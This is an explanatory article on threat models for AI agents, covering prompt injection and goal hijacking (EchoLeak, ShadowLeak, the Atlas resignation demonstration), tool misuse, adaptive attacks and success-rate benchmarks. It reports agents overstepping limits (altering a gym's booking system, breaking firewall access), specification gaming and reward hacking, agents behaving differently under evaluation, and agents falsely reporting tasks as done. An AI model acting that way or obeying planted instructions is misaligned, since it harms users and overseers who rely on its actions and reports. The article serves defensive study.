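# Threat models for AI agents: goal hijacking, tool misuse and emergent harmful behaviour

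## What is a threat model, and what do AI agents change in it?

A threat model describes how things could go wrong with a system. It covers what the system's owners want to protect, who or what could threaten it, the entry points a threat could use, and the assumptions behind the analysis. Engineers have written threat models for ordinary software for more than twenty years. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and often a memory, to carry out a task over many steps. People use agents to write programs, search the web, answer mail and file expense claims. Threat models for ordinary software, or for chatbots that only answer questions, fit agents badly because an agent reads text from strangers, acts with real permissions and may work for hours without a person involved at each step.

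Few people in the field want to abandon the old method. In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, asked developers and security researchers what is new about agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that the basic principles of security still apply but need adapting.

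### The parts of a threat model

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the team has done the job well.

Explaining what AI agents change in a threat model requires a few terms. An asset is anything of value, such as money, a private letter or a person's safety. An adversary is the source of a threat, with particular aims and limited abilities. The limits matter because no system can withstand an adversary who can do everything. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack can exploit. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an older guide from a community that publishes free security advice, defines entry points as the places where a potential attacker could interact with the application. A trust boundary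 separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network. Tufts University advises that requests crossing such a boundary often need a check of who is asking and what they may do.

A threat model also includes assumptions, which are easy to overlook but determine what the analysis leaves out. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-source agent that became popular early in 2026. It assumes that the hardware, the operating system, the core of the agent program and the language model itself are sound. It excludes attacks that poison the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. If an assumption like this is false, the system can fail even when the rest of the analysis is careful.

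### An agent and its parts

An agent chooses its own steps instead of following a fixed script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs human input.

The model itself only produces text. The rest happens through the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and connects it to other software. When the model writes a tool call, a request for outside software to do something such as send a message or run a program, the harness passes on the request and returns the result as more text. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also counts keeping state and resuming work among the harness's functions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that long-term memory is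 stored outside the model and added to the text the model reads when it is relevant. Many models also write out reasoning before they act. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of what an agent is about to do, although it may be incomplete.

An AI office assistant in a firm of thirty people might read the firm's mail and shared files, send messages, make payments and keep notes between tasks. Its permissions are what it may do, such as read the accounts mailbox and pay bills up to a set amount. Its credentials are the secret keys or tokens it uses to prove to the mail server and the bank that it has those permissions. If it runs programs, such as one that adds up a spreadsheet, it may do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. A sandbox can't prevent a wrong payment, because payments have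 to reach the bank.

A first threat model for this assistant might look like this:

| Part | In the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | The firm's money, its private mail and files, the assistant's notes, the confidence of people who receive its messages |
| Adversaries | A stranger who can send an email; a dishonest supplier; an employee without the right to make payments |
| Entry points | The inbox, attachments, shared files, results from tools, stored notes, requests from staff |
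| Trust boundaries | The point where outside mail joins the text the model reads; the point where the model's output becomes a payment |
| Assumptions | Nobody has tampered with the model or the harness; the bank's own systems work |

A security engineer in 2010 could have filled in most of that table. The problems come from three further assumptions that the engineer would probably not have thought to write down.

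### Instructions and data are separate

Much of computer security consists of keeping data from turning into commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces the problem to the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands at the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text from an outsider runs as a database command. The solution is the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and the database engine can handle the visitor's input only as a value.

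A language model does not receive instructions and data through separate channels. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that inside the model there is only ever the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The office assistant's model receives the firm's standing instructions, the manager's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what should follow.

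Prompt injection, named in 2022, exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive through the user's own input. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one route, in which somebody persuades an employee to paste them in. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the agent reads while working, as in David C's example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The office assistant might receive an invoice with an extra sentence asking whoever processes it to treat a new bank account as already confirmed. A clerk would probably find that sentence odd. The assistant may well ignore it too, because developers train models to recognise such instructions, but nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will.

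The attacker needs very little for this. *ATrust* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, assumes that the user, the company that provides the agent and the outside services are all honest. Its attacker can only plant data on those services, for instance by sending an email. This is a weak attacker by the standards of ordinary security, with no password and no access to the company's machines.

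Schneier classes prompt injection with SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a fix like SQL's parameterised query is coming, when there may never be one. He prefers the term "confused deputy", which is established for a privileged program that someone without privileges tricks into acting for them, and he calls language models "inherently confusable". The two attacks are similar, but David C's description is a safer basis for design because it doesn't rely on a fix that nobody has found.

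Papers differ on how far a threat model should trust the language model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats the model as completely untrusted, like a computer user who may fall for a phishing email while the operating system has to stay secure regardless. *Agentao* (2026) describes it as an unreliable decision-maker rather than a malicious one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' attack surface, lists the model's weights among the components that the whole system's security depends on, but tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer can trust that nobody has tampered with the model without trusting what it writes.

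### A tested system stays as it was in the test

Older threat modeling practice already accounted for changes in software. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a chapter from the method's classic period, tells teams to repeat the process as an application evolves. But those changes usually come in a new release, when someone has edited the code and the team can test it again. Between releases, the same input mostly gives the same output.

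An agent can respond differently to the same input each time it runs, so a test only samples its possible behaviour. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a service used worldwide. A team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing such an event.

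The model's surroundings also change. The office assistant's notes are empty on the day of the test. Three months later, they include the claim that a certain supplier's invoices are always in order and don't need checking. The assistant now pays bills it would have questioned in the test, although its program and weights haven't changed. Hugging Face makes the general point that the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools or memory.

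Tools can change too. Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's server may behave differently at any time after the customer has approved it. Permissions can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes systems that check an agent's permissions once at start-up and keep relying on the result, so an attacker can use a permission that should have expired. The same guidance says that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, in which case the result is already wrong on the day of the test.

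### Harm requires an adversary

The W3C's vocabulary starts from a threat actor with goals and motives. It also lets people imagine an adversary to help them think through a danger that nobody in particular is behind. This is less helpful when the damage comes from the system the owners set out to protect, doing what they told it to do.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described such a case. A user wanted only a place in a class at an Australian gym, but their AI assistant altered the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

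The Australian Signals Directorate uses the term "specification gaming" for cases where an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets its objective but defeats the purpose. In its example, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. Training can be part of the cause. Developers train models by scoring their attempts, and a model may learn to get high scores in ways the task's designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For instance, it may make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

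Suppose the manager tells the office assistant to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. One invoice is in dispute, but the assistant can clear it by paying it. The assistant has permission for each step, and no outsider wrote anything it read. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, a commentary on one published list of agent risks, notes that a system can be "working as designed" while it takes steps that a human would be unlikely to approve.

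NIST treats this kind of risk separately, describing models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Researchers' threat models often omit it. *ATrust* includes only an attacker and a defender. Deng and colleagues list three adversaries who plant hostile content, tamper with plugins or maliciously use a shared system, respectively. But one of their own case studies involves none of these adversaries. An agent asked to run a security check went on, through steps that each looked reasonable, to make unauthorised changes to the firewall and restart services, until nobody could reach the machine.

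### Three classes of danger

If text from outside can act as an instruction, an attacker can use it to replace the agent's aim. The result is goal hijacking, in which the agent pursues an aim that its user did not set. The change may be hard to see. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes hostile instructions that look like part of the legitimate task and redirect the agent without taking it over completely. For example, the office assistant might continue to process invoices but send one payment to a thief.

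Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool that the agent is permitted to call, caused by an attack or by the agent's own error. It deserves separate treatment because permission to use a tool lets the agent act on wrong output, and because misuse can occur even when the agent's goal is intact. The Australian guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access to every file. An employee from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Similarly, an employee without payment rights might ask the office assistant to pay a bill. If the assistant pays it, it is still pursuing its goal of helping staff, but it is using credentials that the employee lacks.

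Emergent harmful behaviour arises from the agent's training, task or surroundings without any developer, user or attacker asking for it. The disputed invoice is one example. Another is the habit of skipping checks, which developed from the assistant's own notes.

Other classifications group threats by who is at fault. Anthropic separates misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. NIST has a category for models with deliberately planted backdoors, which are hard to place in most schemes because the harm comes from the model's training but someone intended it. The categories also overlap. For example, a hijacked assistant can steal money only by misusing the payment tool.

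They also reinforce one another over time. An email might ask the office assistant only to note that a supplier has changed banks. The assistant saves the note, and six weeks later it pays a genuine bill into the wrong account, when nobody would think to check the email. Planting false or hostile entries in an agent's memory like this is called memory poisoning. Microsoft's testers spent a year attacking agents in use and often found injection and memory poisoning together. A single successful injection was enough to affect later sessions.

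The reverse can also happen, when an agent's own shortcut gives an attacker an opening. The server that misses its security updates is vulnerable to anyone who knows the old flaws. If, to save time, the office assistant has started treating every message from the finance mailbox as approved, anyone who gets into that mailbox can make payments. The records may not show which of these things happened. As the Australian guidance notes, an agent that acts under a trusted identity leaves logs that look legitimate. Whatever led to the payment, the log shows that it was permitted and made with valid credentials.

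For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting, as ordinary users or as attackers, with live agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. The study documents eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions on their host systems. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The study was exploratory, so it does not establish how common such failures are.

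## How does text that an agent reads take over its goal?

To redirect an agent, an outsider must get the model to read some text and follow it as an instruction. Getting the model to read the text is easy because agents often process other people's emails, web pages and files. Whether the model follows it depends on how well the model separates instructions from other content, and nothing in its input enforces that separation.

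### From an email to an action

Suppose the manager asks the office assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The harness joins the firm's standing instructions to the manager's request and sends both to the model, which writes a tool call to open the inbox. The harness runs the call, adds the emails to the end of the same text and sends it all back. The model then predicts what should come next. If one email contains an instruction to forward last month's bank statements, that instruction is in the model's input, below the manager's request. The model will probably just write the summary, but it may also write a tool call that forwards the statements. An ordinary harness will run that call too, because it cannot trace a call to the sentence in the input that led to it.

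The harness uses special markers to label the standing instructions, the user's request and the results from tools, and developers train models to give these parts different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels affect the model's internal activity. They built probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity and estimate which label a piece of text carries. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text under each label, so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. Then they labelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. Across four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool result. The probes' estimates depended more on a passage's style than on its label, and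 an attacker can choose the style of the text they inject.

The probes also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to give away a file, keeping the planted command the same and changing only the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text. Probing a model is more informative than watching its behaviour, because a model that obeys a web page might have identified the source correctly and ignored the ranking. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest ones.

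### The origin of the idea

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which someone else writes text that the model retrieves, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. They argued that having a model read untrusted data is much like running untrusted code.

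Researchers tested whether instructions planted in text could take over Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and mock applications that could search, read and send email, and keep notes. For Bing Chat, they hid the instructions in a web page stored on their own computer and opened the assistant in the browser's sidebar, where it could read the page. The planted text steered the assistant, often for the rest of the conversation. Filters that blocked certain prompts when a user typed them did not block the same prompts when they came from a page.

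The attacker also had to specify very little. In one test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. When a researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather, Bing Chat asked about the journalist's plans for tomorrow, then about their work, then whether they wrote under a pen name. These demonstrations used 2023 systems and give no success rate, but they showed that an attacker could influence a model without direct access to it.

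### EchoLeak

Two years later, the security firm Aim Security found the same weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which thousands of businesses used (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. Only employees could use it, but anybody could add text to the mail it drew on by emailing an employee.

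The attack began with one such email, which contained instructions but no malware. Nothing happened when it arrived. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched for relevant material. If the search returned the email, its instructions entered the model's input alongside the organisation's own documents. Copilot then picked out the most sensitive information it could find in that input and wrote it into a web address in its answer. Anything in the input could leave this way, including earlier conversation and retrieved files.

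The program that displayed the answer fetched the address automatically, as browsers do with pictures, so the employee didn't have to click on it. The request delivered the data to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past a filter for injected instructions, another for outgoing links and the browser's list of permitted sites.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip some links and images from outside content, and options that keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in certain settings. Stripping links removes one way for data to leave, while excluding outside messages addresses the cause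 but gives Copilot less of the employee's mail to work with.

Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The scores differ partly because only Microsoft's treats the damage as spreading beyond the component with the flaw. Microsoft's reading looks right, since the weakness was in how the assistant handled an email and the attack exposed files elsewhere in the organisation.

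Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, describes a more general pattern in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*. He calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Agents often have all three by design. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent could browse the web, so it could send the data out itself, and the request left from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

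### How far the goal moves

A hijacked agent may drop the user's task altogether. OpenAI found an example in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that OpenAI searches for such weaknesses with an automated attacker trained by trial and error. In a demonstration that The Decoder describes, this attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with hidden instructions to write a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asked the agent for an out-of-office message. While working on that request, the agent came across the email and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, sent the resignation instead of drafting the message. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks of this kind.

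In EchoLeak, the attacker added a task and left the user's own in place. Copilot still answered the employee while leaking data, which makes this kind of attack harder to notice.

An established company can also be the source of an added task. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer's ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese computing provider, began to return a request for the AI agent running them to send back the user's login name and email, the agent's task, its operating instructions and a list of its tools. The company described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. The developer sent nothing, and no evidence has emerged that any other agent did.

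The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba's own service. Identity checks are the usual protection at a trust boundary, but confirming who sent the text could not show that the sender had any right to give the agent a new job.

An attacker can also influence an agent's choices without changing its task. Greshake and colleagues distinguished this from what they called a "malicious side task". They planted text that described a politically conservative or liberal person, with an instruction for Bing Chat to give answers that person would agree with. Although the text named no political topics, Bing Chat's answers to the user's questions leaned towards the planted views on one topic after another. Similarly, a supplier's brochure could bias the office assistant's comparison of three quotes.

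OWASP's definition of agent goal hijacking, as Microsoft gives it, covers all of these cases because it refers to redirecting an agent's "goals or plans". But each case needs a different check. A firm that checks whether the assistant finished the job will catch the resignation letter. To catch an added task, it has to look for tool calls that the job didn't need. A manipulated choice may involve neither a failed job nor an unnecessary tool call, so somebody would have to compare the quotes again to find it.

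### Can training do what parameterised queries did?

SQL injection is now rare on websites. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites relied on databases but few had protection, and that it took a decade of break-ins to bring about safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of attacks on applications built around language models, and doubts that it will end the same way, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in equivalent of a parameterised query. Developers can filter out suspicious text, mark outside content as data or train the model to prefer genuine instructions, but in David C's view these measures try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

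David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, and recommends some of them. The disagreement is about the remaining risk. If designers can't rule out injection, they should assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can do anything the model's tools can do. A business that can't tolerate that risk may have to avoid using language models for that job.

The "next token" argument is weaker than it first seems. These models learned to tell French from English very well, though nobody built that distinction into them. The case for training is that they could learn to tell commands from data in the same way. But attackers work hard to make data look like commands, and nobody has a similar incentive to make a model mistake French for English.

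In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source. The system's rules come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally text from tools. The model should start with all possible responses and go down the ranking, keeping only the responses that also fit each source's instructions. If none of the remaining responses fit, the lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the model should ignore it and leave the set unchanged.

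During training, a second model wrote hostile low-ranked messages, tried them out and revised them, while a short program scored whether GPT-5-Mini had kept to the higher-ranked rule. GPT-5-Mini resisted 44% of the attacks in OpenAI's own fixed test of prompt injection before training, and practically all of them afterward. People who could keep revising their attacks did better against the trained model, breaking its rules in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before training. Those tasks were mostly simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the figures don't measure how often a stranger could hijack a working agent.

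A model that follows this rule perfectly can still be hijacked, because the rule only settles conflicts between instructions, and an added task may not conflict with anything. For example, "Summarise my mail" doesn't forbid forwarding a bank statement, so a model that applies the rule literally would do both. A developer can cover this case with a higher-ranked instruction never to obey text from tools, and OpenAI's injection tests count obeying such text as a failure. But agents often have to act on what they read. An invoice contains the payment details, and a manager may ask the assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's letter. Even when the assistant knows that a sentence came from the letter, it still has to work out whether the manager would want it to act on that sentence.

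Ye and colleagues doubt that today's training teaches models to track sources at all. They think it mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, which would explain why models do well on fixed tests and worse against attackers who adapt. But they did not probe GPT-5-Mini, and Guo and colleagues saw gains against kinds of attack that the training had not included, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Training on more examples may not help much. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

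Some researchers are trying to change the input instead. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists methods that mark each token's source by adding a signal to its internal representation. An attacker can't write this signal into an email. This is closer to having a separate channel, although the model still has to learn to act on the signal.

David C's claim is a prediction about the current kind of model, and a different design could overturn it. For now the evidence favours it. Training makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, and an attacker who fails with one email can send another. OpenAI has good reason to want training to work, yet eWeek quotes a report in which the company called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes OWASP's Ariel Fogel calling it an "unresolved problem".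 OWASP still puts prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language model applications, although incidents so far have been limited, according to the headline of Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

### Is jailbreaking the same thing?

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, for instance by writing something its developer trained it to refuse. Many people also call this prompt injection, a usage Willison (2024) objected to. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts how a discussion that included Willison and Greshake changed its writer's mind about the distinction.

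In 2026, by contrast, Cisco merged jailbreaking into goal hijacking in the second version of its AI security framework. The first version had kept jailbreaking separate from goal hijacking, which covered prompt injection. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that people couldn't apply the distinction consistently. Five researchers would probably disagree on how to classify the hardest cases, and a detector trained on such labels becomes less reliable. The framework still records the source of the input and the appropriate defences at a lower level.

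There is also a theoretical case for grouping jailbreaking with agent hijacking. *IH-Benchmark* treats both attacks as failures of the instruction hierarchy when they lead a model to act against a higher-ranked instruction. Ye and colleagues found that some jailbreaks exploit the same confusion about sources as agent hijacking, though they note that others don't. In practice, an attacker may combine the two. Greshake and colleagues, for example, used a jailbreak inside a planted instruction to make Bing Chat give false summaries.

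A threat model needs to distinguish jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection, although Cisco's merger of the two makes sense for somebody building a detector. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the adversary and attacks the model's safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of a stranger who wants their money or files. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps with jailbreaks but does little for the office assistant, because forwarding a document or resigning from a job isn't dangerous in itself. A barrier around outside content doesn't stop a user from typing the attack in. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a vendor's guide, attributes several breaches in 2025 to organisations defending against both in the same way.

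Some attacks fit neither description neatly. If a stranger persuades an employee to paste a paragraph into the office assistant, the assistant gives the text the authority of the employee, who means no harm. A threat model therefore has to record who wrote the text separately from the channel it came through.

Cisco's framework also distinguishes between an agent that something outside has redirected and one that has drifted from its goal by itself. It counts a case as drift only when there is no identifiable instruction from outside. This rule is reasonable because the two problems call for different controls, but it depends on how well investigators search. If they miss an email containing the outside instruction, for example, they will record a hijacking as drift.

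## How often does goal hijacking succeed?

If training cannot rule out a hijacking, a firm that wants to use the office assistant needs to know how likely one is. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. Even for a single model, this rate varies widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time.

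The definition also allows testers to count success by attempt or by task. If a tester sends ten hostile emails against each of ten tasks, and one email works in five of the tasks, the attacker has succeeded in 5% of attempts and 50% of tasks.

### Repeated tries

If an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the probability of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

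Real results often fall below this curve. The Decoder reports a test of Claude Opus 4.5 by Gray Swan, a security firm that specialises in attacking AI models. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula gives about 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

The likely reason is that a published rate is an average over tasks that differ in vulnerability. If an attack works 2% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 1%. After 100 tries on each task, the attacker has succeeded on 87% of the vulnerable tasks and none of the others, which makes 43% overall instead of the 63% the formula predicts. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, the average after repeated tries is lower than the formula predicts. A firm whose assistant does one of the vulnerable tasks still faces an 87% risk after 100 tries.

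The assumption that attempts are independent can also fail in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one, so p rises with each attempt. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that somebody notices.

An attacker can also spread the tries across many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one email can be sent to a thousand inboxes. At 0.1% per try, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one agent obeys. But many of those inboxes may have the same model behind them, so an email that fails in one will probably fail in most, while one that works may hijack hundreds of agents. The expected number of victims is still one per thousand emails, but they would tend to come in batches with long gaps between them.

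### AgentDojo and the first government test

Much of the research on hijacking uses a test environment from ETH Zurich, described in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. The first version contained 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. In each security test case, the agent gets a legitimate request, such as summarising unread mail, and comes across a planted instruction to do something else, such as sending calendar entries to a stranger.

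*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how AgentDojo determines whether an attack succeeded. After each run, a short program inspects the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. This is more reliable than asking another language model to judge. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task openly, as if the user had requested it, because otherwise an agent that was unable to do the task would look as safe as one that had refused.

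AgentDojo's developers acknowledged that their attacks were relatively simple. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's AI safety institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), showed how much this mattered. The institute's staff tested an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

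CAISI then worked with attackers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

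CAISI also examined five malicious tasks one at a time. Their average success rate was 57%, but some succeeded far more often than others, and the harm varied too. Sending a harmless email to a stranger counts the same in that average as copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. But for the office assistant, a 2% chance of a false payment matters more than a 40% chance of a silly reply. The worst of the five tasks was downloading and running a hostile program, because it succeeded often and could enable further attacks.

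When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The attacks must therefore have failed in most repetitions on at least one of the five tasks, which an average over single tries would not have shown.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Most proposed defences against injection belong to a few families. The simplest family changes only the wording of the prompt. In the "sandwich" defence, for example, the harness repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. A second family trains the model to rank instructions by their source, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Mini. A third uses input filters, separate classifiers that read incoming text and block or flag anything that looks like an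 injected instruction before the agent acts on it. The security company Protect AI made one by fine-tuning a small language model.

Researchers usually evaluate such a defence by running known attacks with it on and off and reporting the difference. But those attacks predate the defence, and a real attacker can see the defence, or at least what it blocks, before choosing an attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences under these more realistic conditions. The defences included prompt wording, training and filters, and some targeted jailbreaks instead of injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks were adapted to each defence using mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search or human attackers. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the twelve defences.

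Google DeepMind studied its own models in a similar way in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). One of its attacks generates many candidate texts, tries them on the target and develops the promising ones further, without needing to know how the model works. In an email scenario, according to SecurityWeek, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, after Google had added adversarial training. That is a real improvement, but few firms would trust an assistant with their accounts mailbox if attacks on it succeeded that often.

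How much weight these results deserve depends on what an attacker can practise on. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker can optimise against the exact test scenario and gets many attempts. Attackers outside the laboratory usually don't know the details of their target, and each failure may alert somebody. That is a good reason to discount the results for an assistant that a firm has built for itself. It is a weaker reason for a product on general sale, since an attacker can buy a copy, practise on it in private and send only the version that works. CAISI's attacks also kept working in settings the attackers had not practised on. For widely used agents, the success rate in adaptive tests is therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve than the rate in fixed tests, which applies to somebody who reuses an old attack.

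### Public competitions

Competitions attract more inventive attackers than a laboratory employs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, run by Gray Swan, whose public platform lets people attack AI models for prize money. The contest covered a wide range of failures, including malicious code and misinformation. In one example, a user persuades an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records. The attacker there is the user, so the contest's results do not directly measure the chance that a stranger's email will hijack an agent.

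A later contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, dealt only with indirect injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, which used tools, wrote code or operated computers. They succeeded at least once against every model.

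That last result is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it sounds, because the average model faced about 19,000 attempts, and even an attack that works once in 10,000 tries would probably succeed at least once. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI found that they were large, and that more capable models were not always more robust. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American models.

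The organisers also tested attacks that had worked on one model against others, and some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten a robust model were particularly likely to beat a weaker one, but attacks that had beaten a weak model transferred less reliably to robust ones. This asymmetry matters when interpreting the benchmark that developers now quote most.

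### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan turns the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results on it in September 2026, OpenAI in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The scenarios involve coding, tool use and computer use, and the attacker tries to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries | Safeguards during the test | Source |
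|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | General misuse filters on, injection filters off | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | The same | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | The same | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | On | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Whatever Google's public service includes | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | Not specified | OpenAI |

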